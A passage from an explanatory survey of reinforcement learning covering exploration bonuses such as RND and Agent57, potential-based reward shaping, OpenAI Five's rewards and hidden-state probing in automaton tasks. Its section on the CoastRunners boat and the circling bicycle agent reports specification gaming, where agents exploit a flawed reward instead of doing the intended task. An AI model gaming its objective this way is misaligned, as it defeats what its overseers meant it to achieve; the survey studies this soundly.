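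They compared this bonus with RND and with no bonus, using PPO, a common method for training policies. Most of their runs lasted about 2 billion frames:

| Game | No bonus | RND | Next-state prediction error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
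| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

Both bonuses worked well in Venture, but in Montezuma's Revenge, RND more than tripled the score while the other bonus reduced it by more than 80 percent. Both methods reward novelty, so the amount of specification can't explain this difference. RND avoids the problem at the room's edge because the output of f is a deterministic function of the current screen.

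Noise that keeps producing new images can still mislead RND. In *Never Give Up*, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) built a maze whose walls changed colour at random at every step. The RND agent learned not to walk into walls, which would end the episode, but it did not explore, because moving between two squares kept producing unfamiliar screens. An agent that used features like Pathak's explored the maze by going down each branch before turning back.

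Even without noise, RND led to odd behaviour. Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably reach in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept doing dangerous things, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay unfamiliar because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistency in RND's bonuses by drawing the target network's output from a normal distribution, which also allows mathematical analysis of how the bonus shrinks.

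### When novelty and points coincide

The large-scale study also trained agents in 48 Atari games on prediction error alone, without the game's score. Agents using features based on recognising actions outscored random play in about 75 percent of the games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, each hit creates a less familiar pattern, and losing all lives brings back the familiar full wall. An agent that seeks unfamiliar patterns therefore keeps the ball in play and scores points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers are good at arranging new experiences to guide players through the task.

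In other games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agents did worse than random play. An earlier paper, *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015), found that a prediction-error bonus lowered the score in Q\*bert. The game's appearance changed dramatically during play, and the predictor adapted so slowly that almost every state earned a similar bonus, leaving the agent with almost no information about where to explore.

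### Never Give Up and a family of policies

Bonuses that fade have a drawback of their own. Once a room is familiar, the agent has no incentive to return to it, even if it leads to places the agent has not explored. The Never Give Up agent therefore combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the whole of training:

b = b_episode × min(max(α, 1), 5)

The first factor is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of moments in a memory of the current episode that are similar to the current screen. The memory starts empty in each episode, so this factor does not fade over training. The second factor is a rescaled RND error, limited to between 1 and 5, which raises the bonus for states that are also rare across episodes.

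A bonus that never fades would permanently distort a single policy, so Badia and colleagues trained 32 policies in one network. The network receives the policy's number as an input, and each policy has its own bonus weight β, from 0 up to 0.3. They scored only the policy with β = 0, which maximises the game's reward alone. The other 31 policies work somewhat like auxiliary tasks, because learning them shapes features that the β = 0 policy also uses.

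The table compares this agent with a single-policy version that always pursues the bonus, and with the underlying agent, R2D2, trained with the same kind of loss but no bonus. Each score is an average over three runs of 35 billion frames.

| Game | No bonus | One policy with bonus | 32 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,300 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| Pitfall! | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
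| Private Eye | 32,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| Venture | 2,000 | 876 | 1,700 |
| Pong | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| Breakout | 838 | 864 | 533 |
| Beam Rider | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |

The drawback of using a single policy that always pursues the bonus is clearest in Pong. That agent lost heavily, while the agent without a bonus won almost every point. With 32 policies, the scoring policy played nearly as well as the agent without a bonus.

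The extra policies seem to have helped mainly through the shared weights. By default, each policy learned only from games it had played itself. When Badia and colleagues also let the policies learn from one another's games, the average score on hard exploration games fell slightly.

Sharing weights also had a drawback. In Breakout and Beam Rider, the scoring policy did worse than the agent without a bonus, and Badia and colleagues suspect that features learned from the bonus still interfered with that policy. The bonus made a large difference in a few games where the plain agent was stuck, but over all 57 games the median human-normalised score was 1,354 percent with the bonus and 1,452 percent without it.

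### Agent57 and the choice between policies

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot et al., 2020) first examined the interference in a simple test where an agent and a coin start at random places in an empty 15 × 15 room. Picking up the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The best policy for the game's reward alone is to walk straight to the coin, but a policy with a large novelty bonus should avoid the coin and visit every other square. As the bonus weight β increased, the Never Give Up agent's scoring policy failed to collect the coin more often, even though its own β was 0.

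Their solution was to estimate the two kinds of return with separate networks:

Q(s, a, j) = Q_game(s, a, j) + β_j·Q_bonus(s, a, j)

where j is the number of the policy. This made the agent much more robust to large bonus weights. Removing the separation from Agent57 cut its performance by more than 20 percent on a set of ten difficult games.

This is some of the better evidence for the capacity version of the claim, because one network had difficulty representing two very different sets of values. But besides adding capacity, using two networks lets each adapt to the scale and noise of its own reward, as Badia and colleagues point out. The PopArt results suggested that differences in scale can cause much of the apparent competition between tasks, and the same may be true here.

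Agent57 also adjusts how much it explores. Each of its 32 policies combines a bonus weight β with a discount factor γ. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm, which chooses among options with uncertain payoffs, picks one of these policies based on their game scores in recent episodes. It sometimes picks at random to keep testing the alternatives. Bonuses don't count towards these scores, so once exploring stops leading to points, the bandit stops favoring policies that only explore. Agent57 also trains on sequences twice as long, which helps it connect actions to delayed rewards.

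Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human reference score on all 57 games. The capped mean below counts any score above 100 percent of that reference as 100 percent, so it shows how consistently an agent reaches the human level.

| | Agent57 | R2D2 with a bandit, no bonus | Never Give Up | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games above human reference | 57 | 54 | 51 | 51 |
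| Capped mean | 100% | 96.9% | 95.1% | 89.9% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,358% | 1,360% | 2,382% |
| 5th percentile | 117% | 93% | 64% | 0.03% |

The second column is the most informative comparison. This agent has no intrinsic reward and uses the bandit only to choose a discount factor, yet it beats the human reference on 54 games and has a higher median than Agent57. Agent57's advantage is in the weakest games, and it can't all be attributed to the bonus because the two agents also differ in other ways.

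The last game Agent57 mastered was Skiing, after 78 billion frames. Skiing is difficult because the reward arrives only at the end of the run, not because exploration is hard. A very high discount factor (0.9999) was enough for R2D2 to beat the human reference on Skiing without an exploration bonus.

These results took an enormous amount of experience. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 scored about 3,100 points in the game Alien after 1 billion frames and about 253,000 after 90 billion. The paper's own agent, MEME, scored about 84,000 after 1 billion. Agent57's results are therefore evidence about final performance, and give little support to the idea that bonuses save data.

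### Testing bonuses on the whole Atari suite

Agent57 combined several changes, and earlier papers had tested their bonuses with different agents and amounts of training. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) tested each of the main bonuses in the same agent, Rainbow, training it for 200 million frames on each of 60 games and averaging the results over five runs. The games randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time.

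They tested RND, Pathak's prediction error (ICM), and pseudo-counts from two density models, the simple CTS and the neural network PixelCNN. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge, as was usual in the field, and kept the rest of the agent fixed. The baseline explored with ε-greedy alone. Another version used NoisyNets, which explore without a bonus by adding learned noise to the network's weights.

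The table gives the final score in Montezuma's Revenge and the number of games, out of 60, in which each method's average final score was above or below that of ε-greedy:

| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Games above ε-greedy | Games below |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 780 | – | – |
| RND | 5,199 | 25 | 34 |
| Pseudo-counts, CTS | 5,028 | 18 | 41 |
| Pseudo-counts, PixelCNN | 4,652 | 24 | 33 |
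| Prediction error (ICM) | 2,796 | 22 | 36 |
| NoisyNets | 2,435 | 44 | 16 |

Every bonus beat ε-greedy in Montezuma's Revenge, but each scored lower than ε-greedy in more games than it scored higher. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance, so these counts do not prove that bonuses hurt in a typical game. But some losses were severe. In Elevator Action, the agent with CTS pseudo-counts scored 0, compared with about 76,000 for ε-greedy. In Chopper Command, RND scored 2,700 and ε-greedy scored 12,600. There were also clear gains, such as RND's 57,000 in Yars' Revenge, compared with 44,000 for ε-greedy.

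Taïga and colleagues found that bonuses generally did no better than ε-greedy in the other six games usually classed as hard to explore with sparse rewards. In Gravitar the bonuses did clearly worse, scoring between 1,200 and 1,450, compared with 2,000 for ε-greedy. Overall, they found no pattern of bonuses helping in hard exploration games at the expense of easy ones.

Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge could have made the bonuses too strong for other games, so Taïga and colleagues retuned RND and CTS pseudo-counts on five easier games. Scores improved in those five games, but neither bonus did better in other easy games. They then trained on a smaller set of games for up to 1 billion frames. In the hard games, scores mostly levelled off or fell, and only RND in Montezuma's Revenge benefited from the extra training.

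This is a demanding test of the bonus formulas, but not of the complete methods. Taïga and colleagues note in an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), that they used only RND's bonus, without other techniques that had been critical to RND's results. They also did not test a family of policies like Never Give Up's, which was designed to prevent the kind of damage they found.

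The strength of the baseline explains part of the disagreement. In Venture, PPO scored 0 without a bonus and 1,859 with RND, while Rainbow scored 1,592 without a bonus and 1,555 with RND. In Private Eye, RND raised PPO's score from 105 to 8,666, but Rainbow reached about 26,000 without a bonus and only 19,400 with one. The two sets of experiments differ in training length and other details, but in both games the stronger baseline had already found the rewards that RND helped PPO find.

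Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's prioritised replay may partly substitute for an exploration bonus. If the agent reaches a reward once by luck, it can train on that moment many times from the replay buffer, so it needs a bonus less to lead it back there. This fits the bitter-lesson version's prediction that better general methods make special additions unnecessary, although Montezuma's Revenge was an exception.

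## Rewards for partial progress

A novelty bonus rewards an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, whether or not they bring it closer to the goal. Reward shaping rewards the agent for steps that a person believes lead towards the goal. This gives the agent more specific guidance, but the person's definition of progress may be slightly wrong.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their description of the first attempts. The agent received a reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away. It therefore rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, and collected reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal.

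### A reward for going back and forth

A smaller example has the same flaw. An agent stands on a line, three steps from a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. To speed up learning, a researcher adds +1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step back. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the goal is worth

(1 + 0.99 + 0.99²) + 0.99² × 10 ≈ 12.8

Stepping forward and back forever earns 1 on every second step, which is worth

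1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3

An agent that learned this reward perfectly would never reach the goal.

Penalizing steps back fixes this. Give each position s a potential Φ(s) equal to minus its distance from the goal, so the start has a potential of −3 and the goal has 0. The agent's extra reward is the change in potential. With γ = 1, a step forward gives +1, a step back gives −1, and the loop gives a total of 0. The extra reward on any route from the start to the goal adds up to 3, regardless of the route's length.

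### Why a potential leaves the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this works in general. Take any function Φ of the state and add

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The optimal policies for the new reward are then exactly the optimal policies for the old one.

A short proof adds up F along one run of the agent, with the usual discounting:

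[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, only two terms are left:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes the return by −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started but not on what it did. Averaging over chance events gives, for every policy π,

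V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s)

where V is the policy's value under the old reward and V′ its value under the new one. Subtracting the same number from every policy's value can't change which policy is best. It also preserves the gaps between policies, so, as Klassen points out, a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

If an episode stops at step T, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and it may differ from one ending to another. Setting Φ to zero in every end state removes it. When γ = 1, discounting doesn't shrink the term, so the proof also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

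The table gives the total return of three policies in the example, with γ = 0.99:

| Policy | No shaping | +1 for each step forward | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 9.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Go back and forth forever | 0 | 50.3 | 3.0 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

With discounting, the loop's total reward under the potential is no longer exactly zero. Each trip forward and back earns about 0.06, which adds up to 3 over an endless run. But the agent also gets 3 for standing still or for walking to the goal, so the return for reaching the goal is still 9.8 higher.

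An exploration bonus can lower the score by at most the extra bonus the policy collects. When the bonus comes from a potential, all policies collect the same total from a given start, so this limit is zero. Potential-based shaping can therefore specify a task with feedback at every step while provably leaving the best achievable score unchanged.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, adding a reward that does not come from a potential may make a worse policy optimal, unless the addition only rescales the original reward. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards.

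### What a potential can and cannot do for learning

If a potential does not change the best policy, it can help only by letting the agent find that policy sooner. The ideal choice for Φ is the optimal value function. Every state then has an optimal shaped value of zero. The best action has an expected immediate reward of zero and any worse action has a negative one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

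Nobody knows the optimal value function in advance, but an estimate may still help. In one grid-world test that Klassen describes, moves sometimes went in a random direction, so each attempted step brought the agent about 0.8 steps closer to the goal on average. The potential was therefore minus the estimated number of steps remaining, calculated as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms, an agent that starts from Q-values based on the potential Φ makes the same updates throughout learning as one that receives the shaping reward. The human knowledge in the potential therefore serves as a first guess that experience can correct, so the bitter-lesson version of the claim applies only weakly to potential-based shaping.

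A bad first guess can still make the best policy hard to find. Suppose Φ is minus the straight-line distance to a goal behind a long wall. The agent earns reward for walking up to the wall and loses it at the start of every detour. Going around the wall is still optimal, but the agent may take a long time to discover this.

*Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) gives an example of such a trap in simulated robotics. An expert-designed reward for opening a drawer depended on the distance between the robot's gripper and the handle. The gripper could get close to the handle but end up pushing against it from the outside, where it was badly placed to pull. Rewarding only success also did poorly, because the agent rarely completed a task by chance.

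### The boat that never finished the race

The best-known case of a misleading progress reward comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players try to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes training an agent on the game, which gives points for hitting targets along the route rather than for moving along it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

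The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than it could have by completing the course normally.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) treat the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to circling. This interpretation depends on finishing being the main objective. However, the points were the game's own score, with nothing added by OpenAI, and the agent scored higher than people do.

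The boat agent had learned a difficult skill with precise timing, but for the wrong goal, so it would be misleading to count it as evidence that extra specification makes agents less capable. The same is true of the bicycle agent, which had to learn to stay upright to ride in circles. A denser reward can speed up learning without changing the goal, as in potential-based shaping, but an inexact one can change the goal.

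An inexact reward may also become more harmful as agents improve. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error that a poorer algorithm would miss. Under the capacity version of the claim, the harm should instead fade as networks grow.

### How shaping shrinks the search

Many practitioners shape rewards by hand even though theorists recommend exploration bonuses. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this is because shaping can make it unnecessary to explore large parts of the environment. Without prior knowledge, even the best exploration method has to visit every state at least once in the worst case.

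They analysed an algorithm called UCBVI-Shaped, which starts with a rough estimate Ṽ of the optimal value V\*. The estimate may be wrong, but some factor β ≥ 1 must satisfy

V\*(s) ≤ β·Ṽ(s)

in every state. The algorithm uses Ṽ in two ways. It scales the exploration bonus, which becomes roughly Ṽ/√N after N visits, so places that look unpromising get a smaller bonus. It also caps the agent's own value estimate for each state at β·Ṽ(s).

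Suppose the agent stands at a junction where the right-hand corridor is truly worth 0.9. The estimate for the left-hand corridor is 0.4 and β is 1.5, so the left-hand corridor can be worth at most 0.6. After a few visits the agent stops going left, and it never has to explore the rooms it can reach only that way. An agent with a plain count-based bonus would keep returning until those rooms were familiar too.

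Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total return the agent loses over T episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term in their upper limit on regret is

H·β·Ṽ_max·√(S·A·T)

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽ_max is the largest value in the estimate, A is the number of actions, and S is the number of states that the estimate does not rule out. Dividing by T gives the average loss per episode, which is proportional to √(S/T). If shaping rules out half the states, the agent needs half as many episodes to reach the same guaranteed average.

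In simulated mazes, the shaped algorithm beat the unshaped one. Shaping helped most when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor with the goal at one end, because the agent could ignore the other half. The gain was smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration led the same way. Moderate errors in Ṽ made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning, especially where only a few paths led to the goal.

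The mazes were small, and Gupta and colleagues made each Ṽ by distorting the true optimal values, which a designer would not normally have. The guarantee also covers only estimates that are too high, or moderately too low for the chosen β. If Ṽ were 0.4 for the corridor worth 0.9, the cap of 0.6 would undervalue the best route, and the agent might abandon it.

Gupta and colleagues note that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping, the method the theory describes. They usually design rewards by judgement instead, which may bias the agent.

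### OpenAI Five and the reward for winning

OpenAI Five is a large-scale example of training with a reward designed by judgement. It played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or some 20,000 steps for the agent. In April 2019, OpenAI Five became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport.

For *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) chose the reward at the start of the project, using their own knowledge of the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. Winning was worth 5 points to each hero. Destroying a defensive tower earned between 2.25 and 4.5 points, destroying a barracks earned 6, and a hero who died lost 1. Heroes also earned small amounts for gold and experience.

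Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potentials, but the guarantee does not apply because, for example, a hero is rewarded for gaining gold but not penalized for spending or losing it. The health reward is closer to a potential. It follows the change in health, so the penalty for an injury and the reward for recovering roughly cancel.

Three adjustments limited the distortion or made learning easier. The first subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so two teams that gathered gold equally fast earned no net reward for it. The second cut every reward except the win reward by 40 percent every ten minutes, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the game. After half an hour, a barracks was worth about 1.3 points instead of 6. The third, a setting called team spirit, controlled how much heroes shared their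 rewards. Keeping it low early in training gave each hero clearer feedback on its own actions.

The team also trained a smaller agent on wins and losses alone. To their surprise, it learned to beat a hand-written program consistently. On the TrueSkill rating scale, where random play scores 0, the program scored about 100 and the agent reached 155. The version that beat the world champions scored 254, but after far more training. The win-or-loss agent needed much more experience than an agent of similar scale trained with shaped rewards.

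The two small agents also differed in how far ahead they looked. The shaped agent had a horizon of 180 seconds and the other a horizon of one hour. With the shorter horizon, a win 45 minutes away would count for roughly

e^(−2700/180) ≈ 0.0000003

of its value, compared with about 0.47 for the longer one. An agent with no other reward could hardly learn from a signal that faint. Shaping made the short horizon workable, so some of the gain in speed may have come from the horizon itself.

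Berner and colleagues watched the games and judged that the win-or-loss agent played less effectively at the start of a game but had learned to coordinate fights nearer the end. One would expect this if credit for a win reaches the last moves first. TrueSkill depends only on winning, so the comparison measures performance on the main objective. It is good evidence that shaping improved sample efficiency, but it doesn't show which agent would be stronger after unlimited training.

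An agent rewarded for partial progress could, in principle, learn to pursue those rewards instead of winning. *Gym-μRTS* (2021), which introduced a research environment for strategy games, uses a reward similar to OpenAI Five's and warns that agents may gain more reward from other good behaviour than from winning outright. It gives 10 points for a win and 4 for each new combat unit, so three units outweigh a win. OpenAI Five nevertheless won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 public games. Its rewards were inexact, but most of what it was rewarded for also helps a team win.

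### Sparse and shaped rewards on the true task

Recent experiments suggest that the value of shaping depends on how often the agent succeeds without it. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained video models on puzzles by comparing the rewards for several attempts at the same problem. A reward for complete success was enough for mazes, which the models could already solve fairly often. On the harder puzzles FlowFree and Sokoban, the models almost never succeeded at first, so nearly all attempts earned zero and the comparison taught them little. Partial credit gave failed attempts different rewards, so the models could learn from comparing them.

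When an agent can find the goal by itself, shaping may only speed up learning. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to turn a crystal to a target orientation. The agent learned more slowly with a penalty of 1 per step and a final reward of 100 than with rewards for the direction and size of each turn, but it performed equally well by the end of training. The comparison used five random seeds for each reward.

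*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains, but also a complication. Its agents move through a small grid-world café, and each has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The other customers follow a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to use. An agent earns 10 points for each goal, and loses 20 for breaking the rule and 5 for a collision. The shaped version of the reward also adds 6 points for a step that shortens the path to the current goal and subtracts 6 for a step that lengthens it.

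This is not exactly a potential, because it ignores discounting, but it closes the bicycle's loophole. A step forward and back earns 6 − 0.99 × 6 = 0.06 points, less than the small cost of taking the two steps. The tests measured only whether agents reached their goals and kept the rule, with half credit for task success if they reached one goal:

| Network and layout | Task success, sparse | Task success, shaped | Both goals with no violation, sparse | Both goals with no violation, shaped |
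|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, familiar café | 10.7% | 39.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional, familiar café | 16.0% | 54.7% | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Fully connected, new layouts | 3.0% | 19.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% |
| Convolutional, new layouts | 11.3% | 17.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

Shaping more than tripled task success in the familiar café, but it did not reliably help agents reach both goals without breaking the rule. The progress reward contains no information about the rule, so there was little reason to expect it to help agents follow it. Whether shaping improved capability depends on whether the main objective includes following the rule.

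The agents with the sparse reward spent more than half their steps waiting, probably to avoid penalties. Without penalties, the same sparse reward produced almost perfect task success in the familiar café. Shaping therefore seems to have worked mainly by giving agents an incentive to move despite the penalties, not by helping them find a goal they could not otherwise reach. Each network had one training run per rule and reward, so the averages over 50 rules don't show how much repeated runs would differ.

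In drone racing, a sparser reward did better than a reward for progress. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) compared a reward for racing results with the usual progress reward for reducing the distance to the next gate. Drones trained against an opponent on the racing reward outperformed drones trained alone on the progress reward, especially on tracks with obstacles, and their skills transferred more reliably from simulation to real drones. Drones trained on the progress reward still did worse when they also trained against an opponent and were rewarded for overtaking.

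The obstacles forced a drone to fly away from the next gate before it could reach it, so the progress reward penalised the start of the correct route, as the potential did behind the wall. The racing reward still rewarded partial progress, but only at the gates, so the drone could choose its own route between them. It gave a drone 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first, with penalties for crashes and abrupt turns.

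## Labels for hidden state in counting tasks

A shaping reward depends on somebody's idea of progress. Designers can also help an agent by labelling the facts it needs to choose well, as Lample and Chaplot did with visible enemies in Doom. But in a shooter game, nobody can calculate the best possible score or list all the information the network needs. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) used tasks small enough to do both.

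### A hidden automaton with a known best score

Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for how each symbol moves it between them. At each step of an episode, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability 0.5, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether the current choice is its own, and how many steps remain, but not the automaton's state. The only reward comes at the end, and is 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

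In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the automaton accepts if the number of 1s is even. A six-step episode might go like this:

| Step | Who chooses | Symbol | Number of 1s so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Environment | 1 | Odd |
| 2 | Agent | 0 | Odd |
| 3 | Environment | 1 | Even |
| 4 | Agent | 1 | Odd |
| 5 | Environment | 0 | Odd |
| 6 | Agent | 1 | Even |

The count is odd before step 6, so the agent must choose 1 to earn the reward. Its choices at steps 2 and 4 did not affect its chances, since it could still correct the count at the end. If the last symbol had been random instead, even and odd would have been equally likely whatever came before. The agent therefore needs to know the state at the last step, which it can work out only by keeping track of every symbol.

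Because the rules are known, Allchin can compute the best possible return by working backwards from the end. With r steps left in state q, it is

V(q, r) = ½ · max V(q′, r − 1) + ½ · average V(q′, r − 1)

where q′ is the next state, and the maximum and average run over the symbols. With one step left in the parity task, this gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 from either state, and it stays at 0.75 for any larger number of steps. Random play wins half the time. Allchin divides each agent's return by the best possible one, so random play scores 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67.

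Allchin trains a linear probe to check whether a network encodes the state. The probe is a simple classifier that predicts the true state from a weighted sum of the network's features. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. The largest possible gap depends on how the agent plays. If the agent makes the count even whenever it can, the count is even 75 percent of the time, so a perfect probe has a gap of only +0.25.

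### Weak learners, shaping and state labels

Allchin's agents use a GRU, a type of recurrent layer, with 128 units. When Allchin trained this network to predict the true states, it predicted them with 100 percent accuracy, even in sequences four times as long as those in training. So if an agent with the same network fails to learn the state from reward, a lack of capacity can't be the cause.

The table compares two ways of learning from reward alone. A2C is a simple actor-critic method closely related to A3C, and PPO is a stronger method that reuses each batch of experience several times. The second task treats the symbols as a binary number and accepts if the number is divisible by 3. The agent needs to track only the remainder q, which becomes (2q + a) mod 3 when the digit a arrives.

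| Learner | Parity, return | Parity, probe gap | Divisible by 3, return | Divisible by 3, probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, five times the training | 0.67 | +0.02 | 0.95 | +0.34 |
| PPO | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |

The longer A2C runs used ten random seeds, and the other runs used five. Longer training was enough for A2C to learn the divisibility task, but on parity it still played no better than chance, and its features showed almost no trace of the state.

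Allchin suggests that random symbols hide the effect of early choices. For an agent that does not yet react to the symbols it sees, the learning signal from a choice in the parity task is at most proportional to 0.5ˢ, where s is the number of steps that follow. After ten steps, that factor is about 0.001. This is a possible mechanism, but it doesn't prove that A2C can't learn parity, because an agent that does react to the symbols can exceed this limit. It also can't be the only obstacle in these tasks, since even PPO often struggled with divisibility by 5, where the factor after ten steps is about 0.37.

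Two added training signals made the hidden state much easier to find in the network. The first was a shaping reward that used the best possible return as its potential, and this kind of shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. It raised the probe gap to +0.30 on parity and +0.35 on divisibility by 3. The second was an auxiliary loss for predicting the true state, which is a privileged label. It gave gaps of +0.28 and +0.36 on the same two tasks.

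The gain on parity with shaping is puzzling, because until the last step the best possible return is 0.75 whether the count is even or odd. A potential equal to that return therefore gives practically the same reward for every earlier move. In the divisibility task the potential is informative, since with one step left it is 0.75 for remainders 0 and 1 but 0 for remainder 2. Allchin may have used a potential that ignores the time remaining, or the gain on parity may have come from the optimiser, which the paper does not clearly identify for these runs.

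### Larger counters and the value of a label

The state loss trains the network on exactly what the probe measures, so a larger probe gap is unsurprising. Its effect on the return is the better test. Allchin trained PPO with and without the label on divisibility by larger numbers, where the automaton has one state for each remainder:

| States | PPO return | Change in return with label | PPO's probe gap as a share of the gap with label |
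|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | −0.01 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.94 | +0.03 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | +0.26 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | +0.36 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | +0.43 | 0.31 |

On the two easiest tasks, PPO learned the state from reward alone, and the label added almost nothing. Divisibility by 2 depends only on the last digit, so it is much easier than parity, which also has two states. With 11 states, training on sparse reward alone produced less than a third of the probe gap that training with the label did, and the label nearly doubled the return, from 0.46 to 0.89. The trend is not perfectly smooth, and PPO's results varied a good deal across the five seeds.

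The agents also used what they had learned from the labels to choose actions. In seven agents trained with auxiliary losses, Allchin edited the features to encode a false state. The agents switched their preferred action to the one that suited the false state in 32 to 68 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 21 percent for random edits of the same size.

An agent can encode the state and still play poorly. In a task where the last four symbols must be 1000, PPO without any label had a probe gap of +0.62 but a return of only 0.41. A state label does little for such an agent, because its difficulty is in choosing actions.

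The number of states matters less than whether some symbol takes two different states to the same next state. Parity and the larger counters have no such symbol, so an agent that miscounts one symbol stays wrong until it makes another mistake. Allchin generated 153 random automata and trained PPO on each. PPO failed to learn the state adequately in 86 of the 103 automata without such a symbol, and in 20 of the 50 with one. Allchin had again checked that the network could represent the states.

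### Predicting symbols and seeing the state

A true state label is usually unavailable, so Allchin also tried predicting the symbol at the current step, which needs no such label. On parity and divisibility by 3, this did not improve the return and sometimes lowered it. The environment's symbols are random, so predicting them teaches the agent nothing, and the agent's own symbols depend on the state only if it already uses the state to choose them. Next-screen prediction in Atari is more useful because the next screen depends on what is happening in the game.

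Allchin then made the observations more informative. In the task of divisibility by 5, the agent saw an extra symbol at each step. With probability β this symbol identified the current state, and otherwise it was noise. An auxiliary loss trained the network to predict the symbol before seeing it. The last column gives the return on episodes of 65 to 128 steps, when training episodes had at most 32:

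| Condition | Return | Probe gap | Return, long episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra symbol | 0.50 | +0.17 | – |
| Pure noise (β = 0), with the loss | 0.50 | +0.14 | – |
| β = 0.1, no loss | 0.90 | +0.38 | 0.61 |
| β = 0.1, with the loss | 0.93 | +0.47 | 0.80 |

The third row shows that nearly all of the gain in return from 0.50 to 0.93 came from seeing the extra symbol rather than from the loss, even though the symbol was informative only a tenth of the time. The loss mainly helped on long episodes. Mirowski and colleagues found the opposite in mazes, where predicting depth helped more than receiving it as an input. A maze agent can estimate depth from the picture it already has, but the extra symbol gave Allchin's agent a chance to correct a wrong count. The first two rows come from three seeds and the others from five.

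### Hints in supervised learning

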